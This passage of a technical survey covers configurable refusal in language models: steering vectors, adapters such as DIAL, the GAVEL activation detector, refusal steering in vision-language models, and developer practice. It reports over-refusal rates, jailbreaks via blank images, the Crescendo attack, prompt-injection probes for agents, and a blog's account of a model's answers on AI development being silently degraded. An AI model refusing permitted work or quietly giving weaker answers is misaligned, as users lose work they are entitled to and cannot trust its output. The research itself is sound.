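With any of these methods, the operator has to test refusal and over-refusal again after changing the policy or the model.

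As the last row shows, fine-tuning can vary by request, just as steering can. A change merged into the weights gives every user of that copy the same policy, but Blum and colleagues point to serving systems, such as S-LoRA, that share one base model and select a different adapter for each request. vLLM supports such adapters without modification, whereas steering needs an extension. A steering vector is much smaller than an adapter, at 8 kilobytes per layer for Llama 3.1 8B, so an operator can store far more of them. But a company that serves several customers also has to keep their interventions separate, and OrigaMI does not strictly isolate the memory of one intervention from another.

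### Changing the policy

Making a policy stricter or looser requires changing only the threshold or steering strength, but the new value may not suit every prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength gave poor results across varied inputs.

A new topic normally needs a new set of labelled prompts for the gate. *DIAL* suggests a way to avoid this. Its adapter reads a written instruction and a level α, so one adapter per model can handle instructions it has never seen. During training, the adapter learns to imitate a mixture of the model's own predictions with and without the instruction:

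p(next token) ∝ p_without^(1−α) × p_with^α

Setting α = 1 has the same effect as putting the instruction in the prompt, and higher values exaggerate that effect. Suppose the next word must be "Yes" or "No", and an instruction raises the probability of "No" from 20% to 60%. With the mixture, the probability of "No" is 38% at α = 0.5 and 90% at α = 2. The training needs instructions and requests but no labelled responses.

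One of the paper's examples is a company that sets a level for the instruction "Do not give investment advice", but the experiments covered concepts, personas and verifiable requirements such as output format, not refusal. On IFEval, Gemma 2 9B followed all the instructions in 72.8% of prompts when it received them as text, 53.8% with the adapter alone at its highest level, and 77.4% with both. An operator would do well to put a new policy in the system prompt first, and add steering if the prompt proves too weak.

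### Reusable rules: GAVEL

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, take another approach, which is to split policies into parts that many policies share. They call these parts cognitive elements. Their 23 elements include creating content, making a threat, building trust and discussing tax. A policy is a logical rule over the elements, so an operator can write a new one without retraining the detector. The rule for phishing is:

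refuse if creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)

To build the detector, the team had GPT-4.1 write short texts for each element, and the target model revised each text while instructed to think about that element. The team then trained a small network on the activations recorded during these revisions, using 300 samples per element, or 6,900 in all, to detect the elements in each group of five tokens. Several rules can use the same element. For example, "creating content" appears in the rules for phishing, racism, anti-LGBTQ content and election propaganda.

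The table shows average results for Mistral 7B on nine kinds of misuse. The harmless conversations covered closely related subjects, such as an ethnic group's culture. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse detected and the share of harmless conversations not flagged.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 96% | Under 1% |
| Activation classifier trained on each kind of misuse | 92% | 7% |
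| Llama Guard 4, which reads the text | 93% | 3% |
| CAST | 59% | 60% |

GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, which may have improved GAVEL's test results. On ordinary conversations from other sources, GAVEL flagged 0.8% of one collection but 8.8% of another. If each flag led to a refusal, 8.8% would be a serious rate of over-refusal.

One possible cause is that the experiments typically looked for elements anywhere in the conversation. The rule for tax scams requires only a threat and a mention of tax. A user could satisfy it by asking about a tax form and, an hour later, requesting a threatening line for a film villain. Rozenfeld and colleagues say that a shorter window is possible and may capture context better.

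The rules reduce labelling but don't remove it. GAVEL needs no harmless training examples, but the team used 50 misuse conversations from each category to set the detection thresholds. Adding an element also requires new texts and a retrained detector. The team has released a tool that writes elements, rules and texts from a policy description. Without manual work, the tool produced rules that detected 97% of examples in an outside test of political risk.

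A language model acting as a judge is an even simpler alternative, because the operator only has to describe the policy. GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL on plain conversations. But when harmless chatter diluted the harmful material, GPT-4 detected only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of those about election interference, while GAVEL still detected more than 85% in every category.

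GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral needed per token. The experiments tested only detection, so the effect of connecting a rule to a refusal vector is unknown. In July, shortly before GAVEL's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) described it as still a research project.

### Replacing the model

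An operator who changes models can reuse the labelled prompts but not the vectors or settings. Ko and colleagues likewise describe vLLM Hook's configuration files as specific to a model and a task. If the new model has a different architecture, someone may also have to specify where the serving software should intervene, as OrigaMI currently requires.

GAVEL tested this kind of reuse and found that the same texts and rules worked on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4B, though each model needed its own detector. Smaller or weaker models sometimes had noisier activations.

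A separate text classifier has the advantage here because it doesn't depend on the model's activations, but running a second model takes extra computation. Ko and Chen compared two ways of detecting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Using a separate language model as the detector added 9% to the run time, while reading the original model's attention added 1%.

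### Images and other languages

An image can change how a model responds to the same text. When Wei and colleagues attached a blank picture to harmful requests, the jailbreak success rate of LLaVA 1.5 7B rose by 28%. A threshold chosen on text alone may therefore fail once users can upload images. To correct for this, they measure the shift the image causes, so the engine also has to process the prompt without the image.

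*Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies refusal that an operator can configure in vision-language models. Computing a refusal direction requires examples of refusal, but some of these models have little safety training and may not refuse even when told to. The researchers therefore append a refusal such as "Sorry," to each forbidden question. The refusal vector s is the average activation with this ending minus the average without it.

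They then train a small network to produce the steered activation x + λs for forbidden questions and to leave x unchanged for permitted ones. The training also penalises similarity between the average changes to the two groups:

L = cos(average change on forbidden questions, average change on permitted questions)²

Without this term, the model refused 80% to 100% of permitted questions. Another term encourages the network to use the image as well as the words.

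In the tests, the model was allowed to answer questions on one school subject and had to refuse others. Each cell shows the percentage of forbidden questions that LLaVA 1.5 7B refused, followed by the percentage of permitted questions it refused by mistake.

| Permitted subject | System prompt | Fine-tuned adapter | Steering network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.0 / 0.0 | 54.0 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 0.5 |
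| Mathematics | 18.0 / 35.0 | 23.5 / 2.0 | 97.0 / 9.5 |
| Art theory | 28.5 / 4.5 | 92.0 / 0.0 | 97.5 / 1.5 |

Steering was clearly the best of the three at refusing forbidden questions. This result may not carry over to current models, because all four models in the study are old and a newer one would probably follow a system prompt better. The steering network needed 200 permitted and 200 forbidden questions for each policy, so it can replace fine-tuning when examples are few, but the operator still has to label questions for each policy.

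Text in another language seems to cause less trouble than an image. Trained on English text, GAVEL detected 86% to 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories, and flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations. The work on low-resource languages similarly reused a refusal direction from a language with plenty of data. Wang, Wang and colleagues titled a 2025 paper, cited by Yang and colleagues, *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. The qualifier "safety-aligned" matters because a direction can only trigger refusals that the model has learned to give. An operator can probably keep the vectors for a new language but should still test the thresholds with prompts in that language.

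### Long conversations, reasoning models and agents

Each new message in a chat extends the prompt, so developers have to choose how much of it a gate checks. If the gate averages activations over the whole conversation, a 50-token harmful message after 5,000 harmless tokens contributes only about 1% of the average. Checking only the newest message avoids this but misses requests that build up over several turns, as in the Crescendo attack.

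If the gate opens for one message and stays shut for the next, the keys and values from the steered answer are still in the cache and can influence the new answer even though steering is off. To remove that influence, the engine would have to process the earlier answer again without steering.

Steering may work better than a system prompt in long chats. An instruction given once tends to lose its effect as the conversation grows, but the engine can apply a vector at every token. *DIAL* reports promising results from multi-turn tests, though not for refusal.

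Xu and colleagues steered reasoning models to stop overthinking, which cut token use by 40% and improved accuracy. Steering can therefore be useful on these models, but there is little evidence on using it to control refusal. Some methods would need to be redesigned. For example, SafeSwitch predicts compliance after the first three tokens of the answer, but in a reasoning model those tokens would be part of the reasoning.

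An agent reads new material as it works, such as web pages and tool output, so a gate that checks only the user's first request will miss an attack hidden in a web page. vLLM Hook includes a probe that reads the activations before each step and estimates the probability that the next action will follow injected instructions. The probe raises a warning and lets the operator decide how to respond. A steering strength chosen in ordinary chat may also be wrong for an agent, as *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* found.

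### Use by AI developers

No developer appears to have said publicly that it strengthens refusal in a product by steering activations. Google and Anthropic use activations in their services to detect misuse. Blum and colleagues cite Google's work on misuse probes in Gemini, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies have deployed cascades that begin with a probe. The probe, which takes little compute, checks all the traffic and passes suspicious requests to a classifier that takes more.

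The word "steering" can mislead here because Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* uses "response steering" to mean adding instructions to the system prompt after a classifier has flagged a request. That method does not edit the model's activations directly.

The closest known case involved degraded answers instead of refusals. According to *Fable 5's Silent Sabotage*, a post on a personal blog, Anthropic used steering vectors, altered prompts and light fine-tuning to weaken Claude Fable 5's answers about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. For requests about cyberattacks and dangerous biology, the post describes a visible refusal and a switch to a less capable model. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported the company's change of policy on 11 June.
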